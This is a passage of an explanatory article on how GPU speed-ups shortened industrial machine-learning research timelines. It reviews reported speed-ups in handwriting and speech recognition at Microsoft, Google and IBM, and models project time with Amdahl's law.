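# Effects of GPU hardware on industrial machine learning research timelines

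## What a GPU does and how training time enters a research project

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Chipmakers designed it to draw images on screens, but since the mid-2000s researchers have also used it to train neural networks, the kind of program behind modern speech recognition, image recognition and chatbots. Training usually takes far less time on a GPU than on a central processing unit (CPU), a computer's general-purpose processor. Companies that do machine learning research have often said that this made their research faster. The size of that speedup is hard to establish because training accounts for only part of the time a research project takes.

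### Training and matrix multiplication

A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of the field, compared the weights to knobs and wrote that a typical system may have hundreds of millions of them. Training sets the weights. The computer runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures the error in the output, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. A long training run repeats this step many thousands of times, moving to the next batch each time, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

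Nearly all the arithmetic within a step is matrix multiplication. Each unit in a layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. If one table holds the layer's weights and another holds the batch of examples, a single matrix multiplication computes these sums for every unit and every example. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, counted the operations in one layer of BERT, a language model from Google, and found that matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of them.

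GPUs are good at multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications and gives a million results. No result depends on any other, so thousands of small processors can divide the work. A CPU runs a few tens of threads (sequences of operations) at once, each as fast as possible, while a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly. NVIDIA, whose GPUs most of this research has used, explains in its programming guide that a GPU uses more of its transistors for arithmetic, while a CPU uses more for fast local storage and for the circuits that control which instruction runs next. Neural networks have little use for much of that control circuitry. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (Dean, 2019) lists several CPU mechanisms from the previous forty years that machine learning does not need, such as the circuits that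 guess which way a program will branch.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) at Stanford trained the same networks on CPUs and on a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores. The GPU was 12 to 72 times as fast as the CPUs, which used the faster of two highly optimised matrix packages. For the largest network, with 45 million weights, training on a million examples took about 29 minutes on the GPU and more than a day on the CPU.

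Those ratios are speed-ups, meaning the time a task takes on the old hardware divided by the time it takes on the new. A speed-up means little without knowing the baseline hardware and software, since a poorly written CPU program inflates the ratio. It also depends on the task. Raina and colleagues got only about a tenfold speed-up on a network they built from many small matrices, which are harder to spread over hundreds of cores. Copying data also took time. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the job took about 20 milliseconds, of which the calculation took 0.5% and moving numbers into and out of the GPU's memory took the rest. To reduce copying, they kept the weights on the GPU for the whole run and sent the examples over in large chunks.

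As later chips got faster at multiplication, other work took up a larger share of the running time. Matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the arithmetic in Ivanov and colleagues' count but took only 61% of the running time. The other 0.2% of the arithmetic took 39%, because the processor spent most of that time fetching and storing data. Even a chip that multiplied matrices instantly would have run the layer they measured only about 2.6 times as fast. For similar reasons, the training speed-up from a new chip can't be worked out by comparing its specification sheet with the old one's. Training might use anywhere between 20% and 70% of a chip's peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

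### CUDA

For years, GPUs could do general calculations but could be programmed only through graphics software, so researchers had to express their calculations as drawing tasks. Three NVIDIA employees and a University of Virginia professor called the difficulties of this "legend" in *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA*, published in ACM Queue, and Halfhill's *Parallel Processing with CUDA* (2008) described the improvised methods of the time as clumsy.

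NVIDIA (2006) announced an alternative, CUDA, on 8 November 2006 and released it in 2007. CUDA let programmers write for the GPU in a slightly extended version of C, a language many already knew. The new chips came in ordinary gaming cards, the GeForce 8800 series, priced at $599 and $449 (Associated Press, *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips*, 2006), so a single research group could afford to try one. NVIDIA's announcement promised solutions "up to 100 times faster than traditional approaches", a vague baseline. For neural networks, the 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues, quoted in NVIDIA's *Accelerating AI with GPUs*, gave a lower figure of 10 or 20 times.

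Suppose a program has to add a multiple of one list of numbers to another list. A CPU program loops through the lists one position at a time. The CUDA version contains the same line of arithmetic, but the GPU runs it in a separate thread for each position. The programmer groups the threads into blocks that must not depend on one another, so the chip can run the blocks in any order, on as many processors as it has. A program for a small GPU therefore also runs on a large one. This may matter as much for research time as the initial speed-up from moving to a GPU, because a team that has converted its code can move to bigger chips with much less work. Most teams no longer need to do the first conversion themselves, because libraries such as cuBLAS (for matrix arithmetic) and cuDNN (for neural networks) already contain the GPU code.

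### From a faster chip to an earlier finishing date

Let a project take H days of human work: reading, writing code, deciding what to try, making sense of results. Let it also need n experiments of r days each, which must run one after another because each depends on the result of the last. If the people and the machines take turns, the project lasts

H + nr days.

A speed-up of S shortens the experiments and leaves the human work alone, so the new total is

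H + nr/S days.

If H = 100 days, n = 20 experiments and r = 7 days per experiment, the project lasts 100 + 140 = 240 days on the old hardware. With S = 10, each experiment takes about 17 hours instead of a week, all twenty take 14 days, and the project lasts 114 days. A tenfold speedup in training therefore shortens the project by 126 days, making it 2.1 times as fast overall.

| Speed-up S | Days of experiments | Total days | Days saved | Project runs faster by |
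|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 240 | 0 | 1.0× |
| 2 | 70 | 170 | 70 | 1.4× |
| 5 | 28 | 128 | 112 | 1.9× |
| 10 | 14 | 114 | 126 | 2.1× |
| 100 | 1.4 | 101.4 | 138.6 | 2.4× |

Doubling the training speed saves 70 days. Going from ten times the original speed to a hundred times saves fewer than 13 more days, and no chip can get this project below 100 days. The number of days saved, nr(1 − 1/S), does not depend on H, the days of human work, but the ratio of the old project time to the new one depends on it heavily. With the same experiments and a chip ten times as fast, the project would have become 4.7 times as fast if it needed 20 days of human work, and 1.3 times as fast if it needed 400. So a company that reports only a tenfold speed-up in training has not given enough information to work out how much faster its research became.

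The reasoning is older than GPUs. Amdahl (1967) argued that adding processors to a computer would bring disappointing gains because some of the work has to happen in sequence. Amdahl estimated that housekeeping took up about 40% of executed instructions and, even after some reduction, would limit the total speedup to between five and seven times. Computer scientists now call the general rule Amdahl's law. In the project, human work limits the total speedup in the same way.

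### What the formula leaves out

Experiments often do not run one at a time. If the twenty experiments do not depend on one another, a lab can run them all at once on twenty of the old machines and finish in 107 days, a week ahead of the lab with one machine ten times as fast. Many slow machines can replace a fast one whenever researchers know in advance what they want to test. They are a poorer substitute within a single experiment, because the machines must keep exchanging data. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) notes that the overhead from this exchange becomes important in large-scale training.

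Someone also has to keep the parallel machines busy. *ComputeWise* (2026) gave AI agents lists of training jobs to run on four GPUs, without telling them to be quick. In the seven worst pairings of a model with a short list, the median run took between 1.39 and 2.95 times as long as the best schedule. *ComputeWise* tried two fixes, a sentence asking the agent to leave no GPU idle and a scheduling program. The better of the two brought all seven medians down to 1.16 times the best schedule or less.

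Experiments also vary in size, whereas a single r implies that they are all the same. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that served one language-model project. Jobs on 17 or more nodes (servers) made up 3.3% of the jobs and used 73.3% of the GPU time. A project like that may have hundreds of quick trials and a few enormous runs, and most of the days saved by a faster chip could come from the enormous runs.

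People can also work while machines run, so the finishing date depends on the critical path, the chain of steps that cannot overlap. If all the human work in the example could be done during the experiments, the old project would last 140 days and the new one 100, a saving of only 40 days. Real projects probably fall between this case and the formula, because a researcher can write code during a run but cannot interpret results it has not yet produced.

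Waiting for a machine lengthens the turnaround time, the time from starting an experiment to having its result. With a wait of w days before each experiment, the project's total time becomes H + n(w + r/S), and a faster chip does not directly reduce w. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) followed one shared cluster for ten days and found a median wait of nearly two hours for jobs on one GPU and two days for jobs on several. With w = 2, the example project takes 154 days on fast GPUs instead of 114, and spends far more time in the queue than in training. If the researchers had the old CPUs at their desks and could use them without waiting, switching to GPUs would save 86 days instead of 126.

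A two-day wait may be an extreme case. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* also found that the cluster's GPUs were working at 29% of capacity while people queued for them, which points to poor sharing as well as scarcity. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) found much shorter delays in an industrial cluster at Microsoft. There, a quarter of one group's jobs on more than four GPUs waited ten minutes or longer. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) traced most of the long waits on Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, to users submitting bursts of jobs, so a team that launches twenty experiments at once may have to wait for some of them to start.

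A team also spends time porting its code, or converting it to run on the new chip. For Raina and colleagues, the main challenge was redesigning the learning algorithms to fit the hardware. In the example, 30 days of porting would have used up about a quarter of the time saved. Porting time has fallen as libraries have improved, but not to zero. In 2016 Kurt Keutzer of the University of California, Berkeley, told Communications of the ACM that programming GPUs for high efficiency was still very difficult and that people who knew both GPUs and neural networks well were very rare.

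The most important omission for the history of GPUs is that researchers may not want to finish early. Gustafson (1988) objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that nobody outside academic research runs a problem of fixed size on ever larger machines. People who get a faster computer enlarge the problem until it again takes as long as they are willing to wait. Dean made the same observation about neural networks, saying that if one chip could solve today's problem in a reasonable time, researchers would often just want to solve a larger one.

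In the example, the team could make each experiment ten times as large and still finish in 240 days, which saves no time compared with the original project. The enlarged project would have taken 100 + 20 × 70 = 1,500 days on the old hardware, so by that comparison the GPU made it 6.25 times as fast and saved more than three years, although nobody would have started a 1,500-day project. Both comparisons are correct, and the time saved depends on which project is the baseline.

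A faster chip helps less with running more experiments than with running larger ones. If the 100 days of human work consist of five days for each of the twenty experiments, researchers can run 42 experiments in 240 days on the faster chip, about twice as many as before, and their own time becomes the bottleneck. A short turnaround may also change which ideas they try, which the formula doesn't account for.

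### Estimating what would have happened

Whoever credits a GPU with saving time is comparing a project that took place with one that did not. A counterfactual estimate is an estimate of what would have happened, and when, had the hardware been different. People have built such estimates for machine learning research in five ways:

- Scaling run times means multiplying the measured time on the new hardware by the speed-up, which is how a day of training on a GPU becomes several weeks on a CPU.
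- Shifting a hardware trend means asking when slower chips would have reached the same performance; on Epoch AI's trend, in which performance doubles every 2.3 years, a tenfold gain takes 7.7 years.
- Asking researchers means having the people who did the work judge how much longer it would have taken them with less hardware.
- Comparing labs with different access means setting a lab that has few or old GPUs beside one that has many, and treating the gap between their results as the effect of the hardware.
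- Fitting a production function means choosing a formula that relates research output to inputs such as labour and compute (the amount of calculation available), matching it to past data, and working out the output again with less compute.

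## Handwriting recognition, 2004–2011: the first reported speed-ups

Scaling run times is the simplest of these five methods, but its accuracy depends on the speed-up used. Early papers on training neural networks with GPUs reported speed-ups from about 3 to more than 70, so one day on a GPU could equal anywhere from about three days to more than ten weeks of CPU time. Most of these papers were about recognizing handwritten or printed characters, and the industrial ones came from Microsoft.

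### Graphics cards at Microsoft

Training a handwriting recogniser at Microsoft took between one week and more than three, depending on the language. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, called this a major bottleneck. For printed text, the bottleneck was the speed of the finished program, which could read only about 1,000 characters a second.

The three researchers distrusted special-purpose hardware. One of them had seen or joined several failed projects with analog chips, reprogrammable chips and parallel computers, which tended to be expensive, unreliable and obsolete within a few years. By contrast, a high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and the next generation would run the same code faster.

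CUDA did not exist yet, so the researchers had to write the training program as a series of drawing operations. They stored the network's numbers as pixel values and wrote about twenty pixel shaders, small programs that work out the colour of each pixel in a shape. Each shader carried out one step of the calculation. Adding up a list of products took several passes, because a shader cannot pass a result to the neighbouring pixel.

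Steinkraus and colleagues tested their program on MNIST, a standard benchmark of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their network had a single hidden layer of units between input and output. With 1,000 hidden units, it trained 3.3 times as fast on an NVIDIA GeForce 6800 Ultra as on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. With 200 hidden units, it trained only 1.3 times as fast. An ATI Radeon X800 reached a speed-up of 7.0 on the larger network, but its lower numerical precision lost some of the tiny weight changes that training depends on, which roughly doubled the error rate. The researchers ruled that out for commercial use but thought it might be adequate for quick tests of new algorithms.

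Their next step was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image and so applies the same weights at every position. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, rearranged the data so that each convolutional layer became one matrix multiplication, which they called unrolling. They tested it on handwritten digits and on a set of 94 printable characters, according to a summary by OpenGenus. Unrolling plus a tuned matrix library made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on an ordinary CPU, while the GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast. If the low ends of the two ranges correspond, and the high ends do too, the GPU version was only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as the improved CPU code. Unrolling was still a popular way to compute convolutions when *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* appeared in 2014.

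Oh and Jung (2004), working at Soongsil University in Seoul with university funding, had already reported a larger speed-up of 20-fold on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro in *GPU implementation of neural networks*. They timed a trained network searching images for text, not training, and did not name the CPU. Packing the data into a form the card could read took 88% of the GPU's time. The speed-up would have been about 190-fold if they had counted only the arithmetic.

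Oh and Jung submitted their paper in January 2004. *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, a Microsoft patent application by Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, has a priority date of 9 December 2003, so the two groups probably had the idea independently.

### Speed-ups of 40 and 70

The much larger speed-ups came after CUDA. Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled examples, on patches of nature photographs. They compared the GPU with a dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU. The speed-up rose with network size, from 12.9 times at 0.6 million weights to 72.6 times at 45 million. This was academic work at Stanford, with funding from the US Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

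They also reported cutting the training of a four-layer network with about 100 million weights from several weeks to around a day. This network used the design with many small matrices, for which they had measured a speed-up of about ten rather than 70. At that rate, a day of training would have taken about a week and a half without the speed-up, which is less than the several weeks reported. The upper layers may have gained more than the lower ones, which would narrow the difference.

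Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), at the institute IDSIA in Lugano, Switzerland, returned to handwritten digits. For *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they trained networks with 1.3 to 12 million weights on a GTX 280, the same model of card the Stanford group had used. They reported that the GPU sped up the main training calculations by a factor of 40. The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, a record at the time. A Swiss government innovation agency and a company, Lifeware, jointly funded the work.

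A year later, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) used a newer card, the GTX 480, and reported a 50-fold speed-up. They averaged the outputs of seven networks, which reduced the number of errors to 31. The same agency partly funded the work.

| Work | Setting | GPU | Baseline | Task timed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
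| Oh and Jung, 2004 | University | Radeon 9700 Pro | Unnamed CPU | Running a small text detector | 20× |
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | Microsoft, with Stanford | GeForce 6800 Ultra | 3 GHz Pentium 4, basic code | Training a network with one hidden layer | 1.3–3.3× |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | Microsoft | Card programmed with pixel shaders | CPU code without unrolling | Convolutional networks | 3.1–4.1× |
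| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | University, military funding | GTX 280 | Dual-core 3.16 GHz CPU, tuned library | Training deep belief networks | 9.4–72.6× |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2010 | Research institute, state and company funding | GTX 280 | "Standard microprocessors" | Training plain deep networks | 40× |
| Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | Research institute, part state funding | GTX 480 | "Standard microprocessors" | Training plain deep networks | 50× |

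Better graphics cards explain some of the rise after 2006. They can't explain all of it, as a study from Intel showed.

### Intel's comparison

In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues at Intel (2010) compared a GTX 280 GPU with Intel's four-core Core i7-960 processor. They chose 14 data-heavy calculations, from sorting to image filtering, and tuned the CPU and GPU programs with equal care. On average the GPU was 2.5 times as fast. It was about 15 times as fast at detecting collisions between objects, but slower than the CPU at sorting and at a physics calculation used in games. At matrix multiplication, the task closest to neural network training, the GPU was 3.9 times as fast.

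Three groups using the same model of card reported speed-ups of 73, 40 and 3.9 times. Part of the difference is that Intel's CPU was newer and had twice as many cores as Stanford's. Much of the rest can come from software. Each of the Core i7's four cores can apply one instruction to four numbers at once, so a program that uses one core and handles one number at a time gets at most a sixteenth of the chip's peak arithmetic speed. A GPU that is 2.5 times as fast as a fully used CPU could therefore appear 40 times as fast when compared with such a program. Lee and colleagues re-examined a fluid simulation for which other researchers had reported a 114-fold speed-up, and measured a 5-fold speed-up after tuning the CPU code.

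Reported speed-ups depended on the CPU code used for comparison. In *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, Catanzaro and colleagues reported that their GPU program classified data 81 to 138 times as fast as LibSVM, a widely used CPU package, but only 5 to 24 times as fast as their own CPU code. Comparing against slow CPU code was common enough for Hager to publish a satirical list of tips for inflating speed-ups, which included running the CPU program on a single core and calling that a well-defined baseline.

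Timing only part of the job can also overstate the speed-up. At the University of Toronto, Krizhevsky (2009), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, measured convolutions running 125 to 150 times as fast on a GPU as on a Core 2 Duo, and reported that they took 90% of training time. If that was their share on the CPU, and the other 10% ran no faster than before, then by Amdahl's law the whole training run would be only about nine times as fast.

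The Stanford result needs a different explanation, since Raina and colleagues used a highly tuned matrix library. They attributed the speed-up to the size of the matrices, but their timings suggest that the CPU's slowdown on the larger network mattered more. That network had 10.8 times as many weights as the smaller one (45 million against 4.2 million) and took 9.4 times as long on the GPU, but 42 times as long on the CPU. If the CPU had processed each weight as fast as it did on the smaller network, a million examples would have taken about 9 hours instead of 35, and the speed-up would have been about 19 instead of 73. It isn't clear why the CPU slowed down so much, or whether different software would have prevented it.

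### Replies to Intel

Intel sold CPUs and had an obvious interest in a small GPU speed-up. The blogger mrb pointed out in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that Intel's own graphics processor, Larrabee, had been repeatedly delayed. HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010) reported that NVIDIA's Andy Keane congratulated Intel on announcing that a competitor's chip was up to 14 times faster than its own, listed ten programs whose users had recorded gains of 100 times or more, and doubted that Intel had optimised the GPU code properly. In Computerworld's *battle lines drawn over parallel processing*, an Intel spokesman said that NVIDIA had taken a small part of the paper out of context.

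Keane and mrb both objected that the GTX 280 was out of date. That was a fair complaint for anyone buying a card in 2010, but it has little bearing on the earlier research, which had used that card. Price is a better objection. By mrb's estimate, a newer AMD card offered at least 16 times as much performance per dollar as Intel's CPU, although the estimate relied on theoretical peak speeds. Intel's comparison favored the GPU in one respect, because Lee and colleagues left out the time spent copying data to and from the card.

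Other studies also found small gaps between GPUs and CPUs, but they too had links to CPU makers. Vuduc and colleagues at Georgia Tech concluded in *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration* (2010) that, for moderately irregular calculations, adding a GPU helped about as much as adding one or two CPUs. HPCwire noted that Intel was among their funders. According to VizWorld, IBM engineers ran an image-processing program in 1.82 seconds on an Intel CPU, 1.75 seconds on an NVIDIA GTX 285 and 1.02 seconds on IBM's own Power7.

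The 2005 Microsoft paper provides better evidence. The researchers were promoting GPUs, and one of them, Ian Buck, had moved to NVIDIA by the time it was published, but they included timings for a tuned CPU program alongside their GPU timings.

### Three weeks of training, recomputed

The tuned program used Intel's Math Kernel Library, a package of fast matrix routines, on the same Pentium 4. It trained the network a little over twice as fast as the basic CPU code, mainly because it fetched data from memory in a better order.

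Suppose that a handwriting recogniser takes 21 days to train with the basic code, and that it speeds up exactly as the test network did. For 1,000 hidden units, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The GPU is 3.3 times as fast as the basic code, so training takes 21/3.3 = 6.4 days. Against the untuned baseline, the GPU saves 14.6 days.
2. The tuned library is 2.2 times as fast as the basic code, so training on the old CPU takes 21/2.2 = 9.5 days. Changing the library saves 11.5 days without any new hardware.
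3. Against the tuned baseline, the GPU saves 9.5 − 6.4, or about 3.2 days before rounding.

Nearly four fifths of the apparent saving was available from software alone. Smaller networks fare worse:

| Hidden units | Basic CPU code | Tuned CPU code | GPU | Saved against basic code | Saved against tuned code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21 days | 10.0 days | 16.2 days | 4.8 days | −6.2 days |
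| 600 | 21 days | 9.5 days | 9.1 days | 11.9 days | 0.4 days |
| 1,000 | 21 days | 9.5 days | 6.4 days | 14.6 days | 3.2 days |

The time saved also depends on which code Microsoft's real recognisers used, which Steinkraus and colleagues did not specify. If the three-week figure was already for a tuned library, the GPU would have been 1.5 times as fast and saved seven days. The GPU program also had room to improve, because neither NVIDIA nor ATI had released the details of chip memory needed to tune it.

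The untuned baseline is still appropriate for some purposes, such as a counterfactual estimate, which should use the code that researchers would actually have run. In a passage quoted by HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance*, Keane argued that tuning programs for multi-core CPUs remained a job for experts. A lab without such an expert would have waited the full three weeks, so for that lab the 14.6-day saving is real. The argument is weaker when a ready-made library handles most of the tuning, and writing twenty pixel shaders also took expertise. Saving three days on a single run would probably not have justified that work, but by the project-time formula, twenty such runs in a row would have saved about nine weeks.

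### Large plain networks

The best results on MNIST had come from increasingly elaborate methods, such as convolutional networks whose layers researchers first trained one by one on unlabelled images. Plain networks with many layers seemed to do no better than shallow ones. Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano wondered whether deep plain networks really failed or only needed more training, a question others had not pursued. They noted that finding out could take weeks or months on an ordinary computer, but a GPU made the experiment practical.

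The group trained five networks with the standard algorithm, which was decades old. The best network took 114.5 hours to train, just under five days, and had an error rate of 0.35%. The best earlier methods, both more complex, had error rates of 0.39% and 0.40%. Networks of up to 12 million weights got below 1% error in less than two hours, so the group could see within an afternoon whether an idea was working.

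At a speed-up of 40, the five-day run would have taken 191 days on a CPU, and few researchers would have started it. A tuned program on a newer CPU might have been much quicker. The group's method changed the weights after every image, so its speed probably depended mostly on how fast the chip could move weights in and out of memory. On the two calculations that Lee and colleagues found to be limited purely by memory transfer, the GTX 280 was about five times as fast as the Core i7. At that ratio, the best network would have taken 24 days to train. All five would have taken about ten and a half weeks on one computer, or 24 days on five, compared with 15 days on the GPU. That would have been slow but possible. The group's own CPU was older than the Core i7 and would have needed longer.

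Follow-up experiments by Cireşan and colleagues complicate their conclusion that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". In the 2011 paper, they trained small networks with 800 hidden units, which misread between 1.7% and 1.9% of the digits when trained on the original images. When the group slightly stretched, rotated and warped the training images before each pass, the error fell to between 0.6% and 0.7%. The big network, trained on similarly distorted images, had reached 0.35%. About three quarters of the total improvement therefore came from distorting the images. Simard's group at Microsoft had introduced the most important kind of distortion in 2003, before any of the GPU papers.

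The two advances helped each other. A network with 12 million weights would have memorised 60,000 fixed images, but a constant supply of newly distorted ones made long training worthwhile. Distorting the images took 83 seconds per pass on the CPU, too slow to keep up with the GPU, so the group moved most of that work onto the GPU and cut the time to 6.5 seconds.

Plain networks led only briefly. The Lugano group soon began training convolutional networks on GPUs as well, and a convolutional network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012.

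## Speech recognition at Microsoft, Google and IBM, 2009–2012

Researchers from the University of Toronto brought deep networks to the speech groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM. In 2009 Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto got competitive results on TIMIT, a small benchmark of recorded sentences. Dahl then went to Microsoft Research as an intern, and another Toronto student, Navdeep Jaitly, did similar work at Google. Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton also wrote a 2011 paper with colleagues at IBM. Both Dahl and Jaitly trained their networks with CUDAMat, a library by Volodymyr Mnih of Toronto that lets a Python program do matrix arithmetic on a GPU.

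### What the network replaced

Speech recognisers of the time cut a recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. They treated speech as a sequence of hidden states, each representing part of a speech sound as pronounced between particular neighbouring sounds. A hidden Markov model described how one state follows another, and the recogniser searched for the sequence of states and words that best explained the recording.

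For that search it needed a score for how well each frame fitted each state. A Gaussian mixture model supplied the score by describing the typical sounds of a state as a blend of bell curves, 40 per state in one Microsoft system. The deep network replaced only this part. It took in several neighbouring frames (often 11) and gave the probability of every state s given the sound x. The search needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the state, which follows from Bayes' rule:

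p(x | s) = p(s | x) · p(x) / p(s).

Since p(x) is the same for every state, the recogniser could leave it out and divide the network's output for each state by that state's frequency in the training data.

The companies therefore kept most of their existing systems. They also needed these systems to train the networks, because the old recogniser labelled each frame of the training speech with a state and the network learned from those labels. Researchers had tried networks with one hidden layer in the same role two decades earlier, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint review by the Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM groups. The gains had been too small to displace Gaussian mixtures, and neither the hardware nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and a lot of data.

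### Microsoft's voice search and telephone calls

In *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2012), Dahl, Yu and colleagues limited their data to 24 hours of recordings of people asking Microsoft's mobile search service for businesses, so that they could run more experiments. Their best network had five hidden layers of 2,048 units and recognised 69.6% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 63.8% for the best Gaussian mixture system.

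Training that network took about four days on a single NVIDIA Tesla C1060. Dahl and colleagues reported a GPU speed-up of about 30 times "in our setup" and estimated that the best system would have taken about three months to train without the GPU. Four days times 30 is closer to four months, but all three figures are approximate. The CPU was a quad-core chip in the same workstation, and they did not specify how many cores the CPU version used or how well it was tuned.

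Because each network took four days or less to train, the group could compare more than a dozen variants. The most useful change required little extra computation. Earlier networks were trained to predict coarse labels, which ignore the neighbouring sounds. Switching to 761 finer labels raised the accuracy of a network with one hidden layer from 59.3% to 68.1% on the development set, the recordings used for choosing between designs. The Gaussian mixture system scored 65.5% on that set and the final five-layer system 71.7%, so a one-layer network gave about two fifths of the total improvement over the Gaussian mixture system. It had roughly an eighth as many weights as the five-layer network. If training time shrinks in proportion, it would have taken about 11 days on the CPU that needed three months for the larger one. Microsoft could therefore have shown without a GPU that neural networks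 beat its older system, though by a smaller margin.

The next task, transcribing telephone conversations, may have required a larger network. Seide, Li and Yu reduced the word error rate on the Switchboard benchmark from 27.4% to 18.5% (*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, 2011). They trained a network with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units and about 45 million weights on 309 hours of calls. A network with the same number of weights in a single hidden layer got no lower than 25.7%. According to Hinton and colleagues, an elaborate Gaussian mixture system needed 2,000 hours of speech and several passes over each recording to reach 18.6%.

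Run times for a network of this size come from a follow-up at Microsoft. Chen, Eversole and colleagues (2012), in *Pipelined Back-Propagation for Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, trained it in 5.4 days on one Tesla S2070, and then made the task larger:

| Network | Hours of speech | Days on one GPU | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million weights, 9,304 states | 309 | 5.4 | 19.8% |
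| 32,000 states | 309 | 11.5 | 19.5% |
| The same, with training speech relabelled by a network | 309 | 19.8 | 18.9% |
| 32,000 states, more speech | 2,000 | 39.1 | 16.0% |
| The same, with larger layers (156 million weights) | 2,000 | 58.8 | 15.6% |

Dahl and colleagues had guessed that training on 2,000 hours of speech would take about 50 days on one GPU, which was close to the actual time. The table also illustrates Gustafson's point about faster computers, since the group used them to train larger models for longer. Chen and colleagues remarked that a few years earlier people had accepted a few weeks as the normal time to train a model, but two months was longer than they were willing to wait.

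### One GPU against hundreds of servers

Training a Gaussian mixture system was slow too, but companies could spread the work over hundreds or thousands of servers. Each server collected statistics from its own recordings, and the servers combined their results only after hundreds of millions of frames. Standard neural network training, however, updates all the weights every few hundred frames. Chen and colleagues calculated that for a network of 100 million weights, each server would have to send 400 megabytes of corrections and receive 400 megabytes of new weights at every update. A GPU completed an update in about half a second.

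Even two GPUs in one computer were hard to use together. Seide's group had split every layer across two C1060 cards and gained only 25% in speed. On newer, faster cards, the same method was slower than using one card, probably because calculation had sped up more than copying data between cards. Chen and colleagues instead gave each card different layers, so that batches of speech moved from card to card as on an assembly line. Each card worked with slightly outdated weights, which did no harm as long as the batches were small. They also split the very large output layer between two cards. Training on four GPUs was 3.3 times as fast as on one and produced an equally accurate model. At that speed, the 59-day run would take about 18 days.

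The four groups agreed that training time was still a problem. Hinton and colleagues called the GPU the most effective way to parallelise training and put its speed-up at "between one and two orders of magnitude", or 10 to 100 times. But they still described the main stage of training as a serious bottleneck, and named the difficulty of using large clusters as the biggest disadvantage of neural networks compared with Gaussian mixtures. The groups tested design variations on TIMIT, which was small, and used the designs that worked there as starting points for the large tasks, where an extensive search would have taken too much computing.

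### Google's faster CPU code

Google had large CPU clusters with few GPUs, so its researchers had a reason to see how fast they could make CPU code run. *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* (Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao, 2011) compared the speed of a speech network on an Intel Xeon chip and on a Tesla C2070 GPU in the same machine.

| Program | Seconds of computing per second of speech |
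|---|---|
| CPU, plain code | 3.89 |
| CPU, tuned, ordinary precision | 1.36 |
| CPU, tuned, 8-bit numbers | 0.47 |
| CPU, tuned, 8-bit numbers, eight frames at a time | 0.36 |
| GPU, one frame at a time | 0.49 |
| GPU, 128 frames at a time | 0.02 |

At its best, the GPU was almost 200 times as fast as the plain CPU code and 18 times as fast as the best CPU program in the table. The CPU was slightly faster when both chips processed one frame at a time. The CPU tests seem to have used only one of the chip's four cores, so a program that used all four might have narrowed the gap further.

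These timings, however, are for running a trained network. Vanhoucke and colleagues wrote that their techniques "extend readily to neural network training" but did not test this, and some of the techniques probably would not have worked as well there. In training, 8-bit numbers could lose small weight changes, as the ATI card had in Microsoft's handwriting tests. Training also processes hundreds of frames at a time, which suits the GPU. The 2.9-fold speedup from tuning the code at ordinary precision is the part of the gain most likely to carry over.

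The CPU work was more useful for getting the network into a product. With 8-bit numbers, the complete recogniser processed nine out of ten recordings in at most 0.90 seconds per second of speech, down from 2.91, and was just as accurate. Google could therefore train a network on a few GPUs and run it on its existing servers.

### Did the groups with GPUs get there sooner?

Google trained its first large speech networks on GPUs. Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, used a machine with four Tesla C2070 cards and ran each training job on one card. A single pass over about 5,800 hours of voice search recordings took 321 hours, or about 13 days. They described the training schedule in two ways. One implies about 17 days plus a shorter preliminary stage, and the other implies about 80 days. They trained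 on a third of the data at first because computing speed was limited.

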